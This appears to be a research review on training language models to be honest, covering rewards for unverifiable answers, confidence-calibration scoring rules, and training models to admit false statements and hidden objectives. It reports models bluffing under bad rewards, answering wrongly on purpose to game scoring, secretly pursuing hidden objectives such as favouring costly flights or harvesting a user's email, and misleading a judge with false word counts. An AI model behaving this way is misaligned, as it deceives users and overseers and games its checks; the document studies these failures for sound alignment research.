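Bottman and Oblomkov mainly ask what happens when a model is rewarded for a claim that nobody can check. Suppose a model has to classify a computer program as "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure by running the program. Testing can't confirm a "correct" answer, because the program may still fail on an untested input. The reward is $b$ for answering "correct" on any program, $r$ for answering "buggy" with a valid failing input, and zero for answering "buggy" without one.

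On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding failing inputs, so it earns $pr$ on average. If $k$ of a group's $n$ responses bluff and the rest make an attempt, the group's expected average is $(kb + (n-k)pr)/n$. Subtracting this from each payoff gives

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

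Training favours honest attempts over bluffs only when $pr > b$, where $p$ is the probability that an attempt finds a valid input, $r$ is the reward for finding one, and $b$ is the reward for answering "correct". One of the models found valid inputs in 73.5% of its attempts, and $b$ was 0.3, so $r$ had to exceed $0.3/0.735 \approx 0.41$.

The mathematics task has the same structure, but its unchecked response is "I don't know". Rewarding that response too much makes the model abstain needlessly, whereas rewarding "correct" too much in the program task makes it call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov use "honesty" for the share of mathematics problems that the model answers and for the share of buggy programs that it calls buggy. Both measures are narrower than honesty as defined here, since neither depends on what the model believes.

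Most of their experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows. A proof can confirm "yes", and a complete list of everything that follows can confirm "no". The researchers gave a reward of $b$ for "yes" without a valid proof, so that this answer corresponded to "correct" in the programming task.

Tests of the threshold covered seven setups, four with Datalog, two with programs and one with mathematics. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honesty of 20% or less, and every run at 0.8 or below collapsed. Some runs just below 1 recovered. The simple threshold is therefore a good first guide, but it doesn't explain those recoveries or why honesty sometimes fell sharply in runs above 1.

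### Why honesty can dip before it rises

The simple threshold leaves out the correct programs in the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards saying "correct". Both kinds of program share the same two verdicts, so this push carries over to buggy programs. Honesty on buggy programs rises at a given step only if

$$\frac{r\,\tilde p}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \quad\text{where}\quad \kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}.$$

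Here $c$ is how much higher the right answer scores than the wrong one on a correct program, and $s$ measures how strongly training on correct programs changes the model's verdict on buggy ones. A program that the model calls buggy with probability $h$ has weight $h(1-h)$. $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the total weights of the buggy and correct programs, respectively. $\tilde p$ is the model's success rate at finding failing inputs, averaged with the same weights.

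The weights reflect how GRPO trains a model by comparing verdicts within a group. If the model calls a program buggy half the time, the weight is 0.25, and the program's group will usually contain both verdicts. The weight drops to about 0.01 if the model calls the program buggy 99% of the time, since the group will then usually contain only one verdict.

Early in training, the model is undecided about many correct programs, so $\kappa$ is large. As it learns to call them correct, $W_o$ shrinks and $\kappa$ falls towards zero. A run with $pr/b$ a little above 1 therefore fails the condition at first and meets it later.

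Before training, one programming model with 3 billion parameters called 66% of buggy programs buggy. At $pr/b = 1.25$, this share dipped to 26% after 10 steps and to zero after 30, then recovered to 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, which makes $\kappa$ zero, the share rose to 92% within 10 steps, but the model then called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

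### Checked and random rewards

Below the threshold, bluffs gradually replace honest attempts. But a checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model also gets better at producing them, and $p$ may rise enough to reverse the trend. Bottman and Oblomkov describe these two effects as being in a race.

To test the idea, they built a second scoring rule that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rules had the same expected reward at the start of training, but the random one gave no extra reward for improvement.

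They ran each reward four times on Datalog puzzles with proofs two levels deep, at $pr/b = 0.95$. With the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% but recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. With the random reward, it ended at 1% or less in every run. The success rate of the models trained with the checker had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised their current ratio to about 1.07, above the threshold.

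In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine checked runs ended with honesty of at least 60%, while all nine random runs collapsed. This is good evidence that improvement, rather than the average size of the reward, makes recovery possible. But the margin is narrow. At a ratio of 0.93, two checked runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one recovered within 100.

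### Paying too much for reported bugs

The influence between buggy and correct programs works in both directions. If the reward for a valid failing input is very high, training on buggy programs also pushes the model to call correct programs buggy. This happens once

$$\frac{r\,\tilde p}{b} > 1 + \frac{c\,W_o}{s'\,b\,W_t},$$

where $s'$ measures how strongly training on buggy programs changes the verdict on correct ones. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted a ceiling near $pr/b = 2.2$ for both programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3.5-mini. They then trained each model once on either side of it:

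| $pr/b$ | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models caught most bugs but failed about half of the correct programs. The test set had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so Qwen's overall accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Even the best ratio made Qwen only slightly better at judging programs. The results are consistent with a ceiling between 2 and 3, but one run per ratio is too few to locate it more exactly.

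A measure that counted only buggy programs would have shown steady improvement as the reward increased, but the extra bug reports were often false. False reports earned no reward, but training on the buggy programs had made the answer "buggy" more likely for all programs.

### Generous rewards first, then lower ones

The race suggests a way to train at a payoff ratio that would normally cause collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with the checker at a generous ratio until its success rate rose above the threshold, and then cut the ratio.

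They tested this schedule on Datalog puzzles with proofs three levels deep. In the generous phase, they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and the model's success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set $r/b$ to 1.39, so the product of success rate and $r/b$ was $0.66 \times 1.39 \approx 0.92$ for the original model and $0.77 \times 1.39 \approx 1.07$ for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. The original model, trained at the lower ratio from the start, fell to 4–15% before ending at 20–47%.

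These results support the threshold, but the schedule is less useful for Datalog than they suggest. A checker can confirm both answers in Datalog, so developers could keep the generous phase's scoring, which never rewards a bluff and kept models at least 90% honest. The schedule would be more valuable for programs, where no checker can confirm "correct", but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test it on them. A generous phase with a ratio above about 2.2 could teach the model to report bugs that don't exist in those programs.

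The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps on logic puzzles, short programs or school mathematics. The formula for $\kappa$ also replaces the influence between individual programs with averages. It is unknown whether the same thresholds would hold for a large assistant trained on many tasks at once.

### Whether a collapsed model still knows the answer

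A model that answers "yes" to every puzzle may have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart, or it may still have that ability and answer "yes" anyway. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the activations of the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten versions whose honesty had collapsed. The probe still ranked puzzles whose correct answer was "yes" above those whose correct answer was "no", with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but the probe that Wen and colleagues used on their misleading models did no better than chance.

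The models had therefore kept the information they needed to answer correctly. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapse is bluffing, but the probe's scores had also shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classed 55–98% of the "no" puzzles as "yes", matching the models' own answers. The preserved ranking is consistent with models giving answers they represent as false, but the shift might mean that training also changed which answers they represent as true. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask the collapsed models the same questions neutrally, with no reward at stake, as Ren and colleagues did in their test for lying.

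## Training a model to state how confident it is

Developers can ask a model to state its confidence with every answer and score both the answer and the stated confidence, instead of rewarding the model for abstaining at the right times. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because under some rules a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

### A reward for both the answer and the confidence

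Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence (the Brier score for a single answer). With $c$ for the stated confidence and $y$ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2 .$$

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores only −0.01. Training with this reward is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

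If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - \left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2 .$$

The model does best by stating $c = p$, which earns it $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to 1644 as the year of a battle and a 30% chance to 1645. If those chances are accurate and it states them honestly, answering 1644 earns 0.36 on average and answering 1645 earns 0.09.

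Scoring the confidence alone would not work, because a model could give a nonsense answer at 0% confidence and incur no penalty. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

Adding a point for correctness doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose developers use the logarithmic score instead, which adds $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. This is also a proper scoring rule, so the model still does best by stating $c = p$, and its expected reward is then

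$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward for an honest attempt is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more, $0 + \ln 1 = 0$. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under three scores, each including the point for correctness. Doubling the squared error causes the same problem as the logarithm, but less severely.

| Chance of being right | Squared error (RLCR) | Twice the squared error | Logarithmic score |
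|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer scores better on average than an honest attempt whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. If the penalty is twice the squared error instead, the cutoff is 50%.

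Damani and colleagues tested the prediction with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five numbers with unknown odds and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never right. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to answer −1 at 0% confidence almost every time. With the squared error, it made real predictions, got 34.4% right and was well calibrated. But the logarithmic score didn't cause this problem on ordinary questions, where the model's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

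### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and the model has to combine facts from two of them. The researchers removed one of these two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

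| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
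| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained for correctness alone nearly always stated 90 to 100% confidence, so its confidence didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. This training still reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model got more answers right, but it made calibration worse on the other datasets.

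RLCR's advantage was less clear in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, the RLCR model was about as accurate as the one trained for correctness alone (72.7% and 72.9%), and its calibration error was lower (0.10 compared with 0.26). But a separate confidence model achieved the same calibration error as RLCR and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Using a separate confidence model, however, requires developers to train and run two large models.

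The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating a number, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained for correctness alone to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Developers can therefore drop the analysis, which more than doubles the length of a response, without losing much calibration.

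RLCR also worked on two other models, but not equally well. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2 had a calibration error of 0.38 when trained for correctness alone and 0.09 when trained with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 0.36 and 0.23. On unfamiliar datasets, all three RLCR models still had large errors, between 0.17 and 0.21. If a model gives several different answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR-trained Qwen2.5-7B came close to this on HotpotQA, but its totals on other datasets were often higher.

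Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward that gave half a point for abstaining, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because they tested the model by forbidding it to abstain and asking for a confidence score, which it had not been trained to give.

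### When a confidence reward costs accuracy

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid the incentive to answer wrongly. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For honesty to be the best policy, its slope must be zero at $c = p$:

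$$p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0 .$$

An honest model then earns $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. When we differentiate this, the condition above removes two of the terms and leaves

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

A better chance of being right therefore increases the reward only if a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. In any sensible reward, $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so the gap is smallest near zero confidence. Developers therefore only need to check that $f(0) \ge g(0)$. RLCR just passes, since both are 0. Doubling its squared-error penalty gives $f(0) = -1$ and $g(0) = 0$, so that reward fails. The logarithmic score fails at any weight, because $\ln c$ has no lower limit as $c$ approaches zero.

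Rewards that pass are closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Imagine that a model faces the same question at every confidence target $t$ from 0 to 1. If it states 70% confidence, it answers at every target below 70% and abstains at every target above. With a weight $w(t)$ on each target, its total rewards are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

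Tan and colleagues prove that any such reward passes if the weights are never negative and the first integral is finite. Choosing $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which is the RLCR reward.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing. These are its accuracies by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
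| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

When the training penalty was twice the squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it would give up on questions it was unlikely to get right. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That response isn't dishonest, but users lose answers that the model could have given with an honest warning that they might be wrong.

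The damage varied widely between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, both failing rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, also a set of mathematics problems, doubling the squared error lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every difficulty level, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard problems. A developer who tested that reward only on BigMath would have missed the flaw.

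Developers can keep the logarithmic score from rewarding deliberate errors by giving it a small weight and setting a minimum stated confidence. Tan and colleagues used a weight of $1/\ln 202 \approx 0.19$, which makes a correct answer score higher than a wrong one given with the same confidence, as long as that confidence is above 1/203. They found no sign of deliberate errors.

But a reward that meets the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One such reward, with $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$, left the model with 33% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when trained with a reward for correctness alone. The conditions describe what an ideal learner would gain from each policy, and real training may not find the best policy.

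Rewards that meet the conditions can also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalises a stated confidence that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalise one error more than the other, and the average confidence of three small models mostly shifted as intended. A reward for correctness alone meets the weaker version of the conditions, since it never rewards a wrong answer more than a correct one, but it does not penalise overconfidence, and the models trained with it were the most overconfident.

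### Learning from examples with confidence labels

Developers can also measure how often a model is right and train it to predict that number. Damani and colleagues report that Lin, Hilton and Evans did this with GPT-3 in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), giving the model a question and an answer and using measured accuracy as the target for its confidence.

Such targets require an answer key, which is expensive to produce for many subjects. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) proposes a method called EliCal that needs far fewer known answers. The training has two stages:

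1. For more than 560,000 questions, sample 20 responses and record the share that agree with the model's main answer. Train the model to predict this share from the question alone. No answer key is necessary.
2. For 1,000 questions with known answers, record the share of responses that are correct, and continue training on those shares.

The first stage teaches the model to report its own consistency without sampling 20 responses each time. The second stage adjusts that report towards the truth. A small added component reads the model's activations before the model answers and produces the confidence, so the model doesn't write the number itself.

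These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over five datasets that supplied training questions and five that did not:

| Source of the confidence | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples, no training | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| First stage only | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Second stage only, 1,000 known answers | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Both stages, 1,000 known answers | 0.84 | 0.84 |
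| Second stage only, over 560,000 known answers | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With only 1,000 known answers, EliCal's two stages together performed almost as well as training on the full answer key. The paper reports this as about 98% of the best performance, but a random ranking already has an AUROC of 0.5. EliCal achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over a random ranking on familiar datasets.

The known answers were most useful where consistency was a poor guide. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts, the AUROC was 0.54 after the first stage alone, barely better than chance, and 0.82 after the second. Most questions in the new datasets also come from Wikipedia and have the same format, so these datasets are less of a challenge than their name suggests. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, EliCal still ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than training on known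 answers alone did, even when both methods used all the known answers.

### Matching words of doubt to the model's own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual calibration, in which a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, from faithful calibration, in which stated confidence matches the model's own degree of certainty. Faithful calibration is closer to honesty, though it covers only how the model expresses its certainty.

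Researchers from Yale University and Google Research trained models to write a confidence score after each sentence. They estimated the model's confidence from how consistently its sampled responses supported that sentence. The reward included faithfulness, which was highest when the written score matched this estimate. It also included correctness and factual calibration, because training for faithfulness alone can harm both.

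They then added what they call metacognitive feedback. After writing a response, the model estimates how many of its confidence scores are faithful. If $F$ is the actual share and $\hat F$ the model's estimate, the quality of this self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2 .$$

When a response is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. For example, if 80% of the scores are faithful and the model estimates 50%, then $Z = 0.91$ and the multiplier is 1.91. Less faithful responses get no multiplier, so a model can't benefit from predicting accurately that it will do badly.

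Liu and colleagues report that this method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning and preserved accuracy on the tasks. That comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from accurate self-assessment, because the method also gives extra weight to nearly every response that is more faithful than average. Even an estimate that is wrong by 50 percentage points gets a multiplier of 1.75.

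The researchers turned the scores into words by giving each response to a second language model, along with a list of suitable hedges for each sentence. That model could write "I think" for one reader and "the evidence suggests" for another without further training. Human judges preferred its wording to that of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. The researchers kept this step separate because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat a few phrases, and measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition.

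### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might be learning to detect its mistakes, or it might only be learning to report how consistent its answers are. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this with ten small open models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. The researchers measured accuracy on each question as the probability the model assigned to the right option, and trained the model to predict this number before answering.

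They compared the predictions with accuracy and with a measure of consistency,

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. $C$ is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

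After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics absent from the training set, but the researchers had asked for written confidence before training and used a probe afterwards. On medical questions, one model's confidence correlated more closely with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). On many questions, this model consistently chose a wrong option with high confidence.

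Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test covered separate subjects such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency instead.

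The researchers then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity explains about a quarter of the variation.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two skills. The first is judging how concentrated their own beliefs are, which they can do for any question. This skill appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects. The second is remembering which kinds of question they tend to get right, which an outside observer could also do. It appeared later and did not transfer. These two skills fit the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that a model's predictions of its own success mix self-knowledge with general knowledge about which questions are difficult.

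A model can't use consistency to tell its consistent errors from its consistent right answers. Suppose it answers each of 100 unfamiliar questions the same way every time it is asked, and 85 of the answers are right. If consistency is its only clue to whether an answer is right, it minimizes its squared error by stating 85% confidence in all 100. The model is then perfectly calibrated on these questions, yet it states 85% confidence in each of its 15 mistakes. A proper scoring rule such as squared error rewards the best estimate a model can make from the clues it has, so it can't help the model detect an error when none of those clues point to it.

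The same reasoning explains why the medical model never predicted an accuracy below 25%. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is 25%, and more consistent answers are right more often on average. To predict a lower number, it would need evidence that the option it gave the most probability was wrong.

People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. If consistency is a reasonable measure of belief, a model whose confidence follows its consistency is reporting its beliefs honestly, even when they are false.

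EliCal's results suggest that a model can learn more from a few known answers than from consistency alone, at least for questions of a similar kind. Its advantage on MMLU also fits the finding that consistency transfers better to unfamiliar questions than a memory of past successes does. However, Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered immediately. A model that works through a problem or looks up a fact may find evidence against an answer that it would otherwise repeat every time.

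## Training a model to admit false statements and broken rules

A model that states its confidence can warn users that an answer may be wrong, but it may still say something it has learned is false, or break an instruction without mentioning it. Developers can question the model afterwards, which helps only if it answers honestly. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to admit these failures, first with demonstrations and then with a reward for confessing.

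### From quiz answers to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) describe self-report fine-tuning, in which they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short dialogues where the model answers a question and then reports whether its answer was true. The training set had 385 school-level questions, each used in two dialogues. For example, the user asks for the term for cell death due to injury or disease. In one dialogue, the assistant correctly answers "Necrosis" and, when asked, confirms that it told the truth. In the other, it wrongly answers "Apoptosis" and admits that it did not tell the truth.

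The model trained on both replies, so it learned both to give false answers and to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave a false answer 39% of the time, but it correctly judged whether an answer was true 96% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the model would admit to secrets unrelated to quizzes. They gave it an ordinary task and a hidden objective, which they told it to keep confidential. In one task, the model booked travel for a group of visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, even though the airline's flights were far more expensive. In another, it tutored a user while trying to get the user's email address. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had been pursuing a secret objective.

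They scored the replies with

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{2A + F + D},$$

where $A$ is the number of correct admissions, $F$ the number of false admissions by models with no hidden objective, and $D$ the number of false denials. A model that admits its objective in 97 of 100 cases, and wrongly admits to one in 1 of 100 cases without any, scores 0.98. That was the average score after training. Before training, GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0.

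The trained model revealed less about what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details, such as that the model favoured an airline, which airline it was, and that its flights cost more. They interviewed the model ten times after each task and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of the interviews. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than starting with an open one. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well, partly because some objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

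When the researchers also gave the model an innocent objective to use as a cover story, it revealed as many true details as before on three of the four tasks. The training changed what the model admitted, but it still pursued its hidden objectives as often as the original model did.

### What made the admissions transfer

Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out why such simple dialogues had a broad effect. When they placed the false answers in the prompt and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details on any task. Adding an instruction to answer falsely restored part of the effect. The model seems to have needed to practice producing falsehoods before it could learn much from admitting them.

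Their explanation is that the false answers first make the model less honest, which gives the admissions something to correct. In support of this, a version trained only to give the answers, half of them false, correctly reported whether an answer was true 72% of the time, compared with 99% for the original model and 50% for guessing.

Another experiment tested whether the admissions should follow the facts or the model's beliefs. The researchers collected expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They made two training sets with opposite labels. One taught the model to call the correct answer true, although it seemed to believe otherwise. The other taught it to call its most common wrong answer true.

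Most of the transfer to hidden objectives disappeared when the labels followed the facts, and most of it returned when they followed the model's apparent beliefs. This is unusually direct evidence that training for truthfulness and training for honesty can have different effects. An answer key is therefore a safe source of labels only for questions the model can usually answer correctly, such as school-level ones.

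The admissions may show disobedience rather than honesty, because the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) told the model to keep its objective secret. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time after training, down from 72%, and the researchers traced this drop to the false answers. They think the drop contributed to the admissions but wasn't the main cause. That seems reasonable, since 11 percentage points is small compared with a change from no admissions to nearly complete ones. A cleaner test would use secrets that the model wasn't told to keep.

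The hidden objectives were also written in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model that had acquired an objective through training might fail to admit it because it could not describe it.

### Using the model's own mistakes

In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid teaching a model to give false answers by replacing the invented errors with mistakes that GPT-4.1 had made itself. Two of them had worked on the original study.

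They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, ten times and kept those that it got right 40 to 80% of the time. From the same questions, they built one training set with wrong answers that the model had given and another with wrong answers that it never gave. They call the first set on-policy and the second off-policy. (Li and colleagues use "on-policy" differently, for any false answer that the model has been trained or instructed to produce.)

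Training on invented answers made the model much less accurate. The researchers tested the models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly. The model got 48% of them wrong after training on answers it never gave, close to the 43% for the original recipe, and 11% wrong after training on its own mistakes. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as "essentially 0%" in the introduction and as 9% in the results. Choosing questions that the model had answered correctly would make the rate close to zero, and the 9% may come from asking them again. Training on the model's own mistakes therefore added either about 11 percentage points of error or only about 2.

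But training a model on its own mistakes hardly transferred. In one test, the researchers inserted a right or wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then asked the model whether it was true. The score was the rate at which the model rejected wrong answers minus the rate at which it rejected right ones. Without further instructions, all the models did well, including the untrained one. When told to defend the answer, only the untrained model did poorly. When told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the model trained on invented errors still scored 48 points, while the one trained on its own mistakes fell to 5, about the same as the untrained model.

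The gap was even wider on two of the hidden-objective tasks from the original study. The model trained on invented errors had nearly perfect detection, and it was the only one that reliably revealed its objective when asked open questions.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to call them false teaches it to contradict its beliefs instead of reporting them honestly. They compared mistakes the model made in about 13% of samples with mistakes it made in about 65%, on questions of similar difficulty. If belief were the problem, training on the rarer mistakes should have transferred better, but both sets transferred equally poorly.

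The results did not fit the second explanation, that the model had learned a narrow habit of rejecting its own answers. A model with that habit should reject its own wrong answers but not ones that it would never give. Both trained models, however, rejected 89% of the wrong answers that they would never give. The model trained on its own mistakes was better at admitting the errors it makes, at least when it was under no pressure to hide them. It rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model.

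The evidence against the second explanation is fairly clear, but the first remains possible. The model sometimes gave even the rarer mistakes as answers, while it never gave the invented ones. The researchers note that they can't separate "an answer the model never believes" from "an answer from elsewhere". Their test of belief also used only one measure of transfer. All the results come from one model and mostly from one random seed, which sets chance features of training such as the order of the examples.

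The two studies suggest that admissions transfer best when the model has practised saying things it would not otherwise say. That practice also makes the model less reliable. Developers can avoid this trade-off by leaving the released model unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about its conversations. When Li and colleagues tried this, detection fell slightly and the copy revealed fewer details. The copy was also no longer robust to cover stories on all four tasks, though it still did much better than the original model.

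### A separate reward for confessing

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Manas Joglekar used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) defines a confession as a second response, written on request after the main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and reports any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

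The separation matters because a model would otherwise lose by confessing. Suppose it has passed a programming test by a trick and earned a reward $R$. It then earns $C$ if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts an honest admission with probability $a$ and a false denial with probability $d$. With separate rewards, the expected totals are

$$\text{admit: } R + aC, \qquad \text{deny: } R + dC,$$

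so admitting is better whenever $a > d$. If an admission cost the model its original reward, it would earn only $aC$ by admitting, and confessing would pay only when $(a-d)C > R$. With $R = C = 1$, $a = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$, separate rewards give 1.9 for admitting and 1.5 for denying. With the penalty, admitting earns 0.9 and denying still earns 1.5.

OpenAI's judge has no list of the model's violations, so the method depends on $a$ being larger than $d$. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that it usually is, because telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie. A model that has cheated on a test can point to the line of code that does it, and the judge can check that line more easily than search the whole program for faults.

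One example is a request for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right, which helped it mislead a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the word counts.

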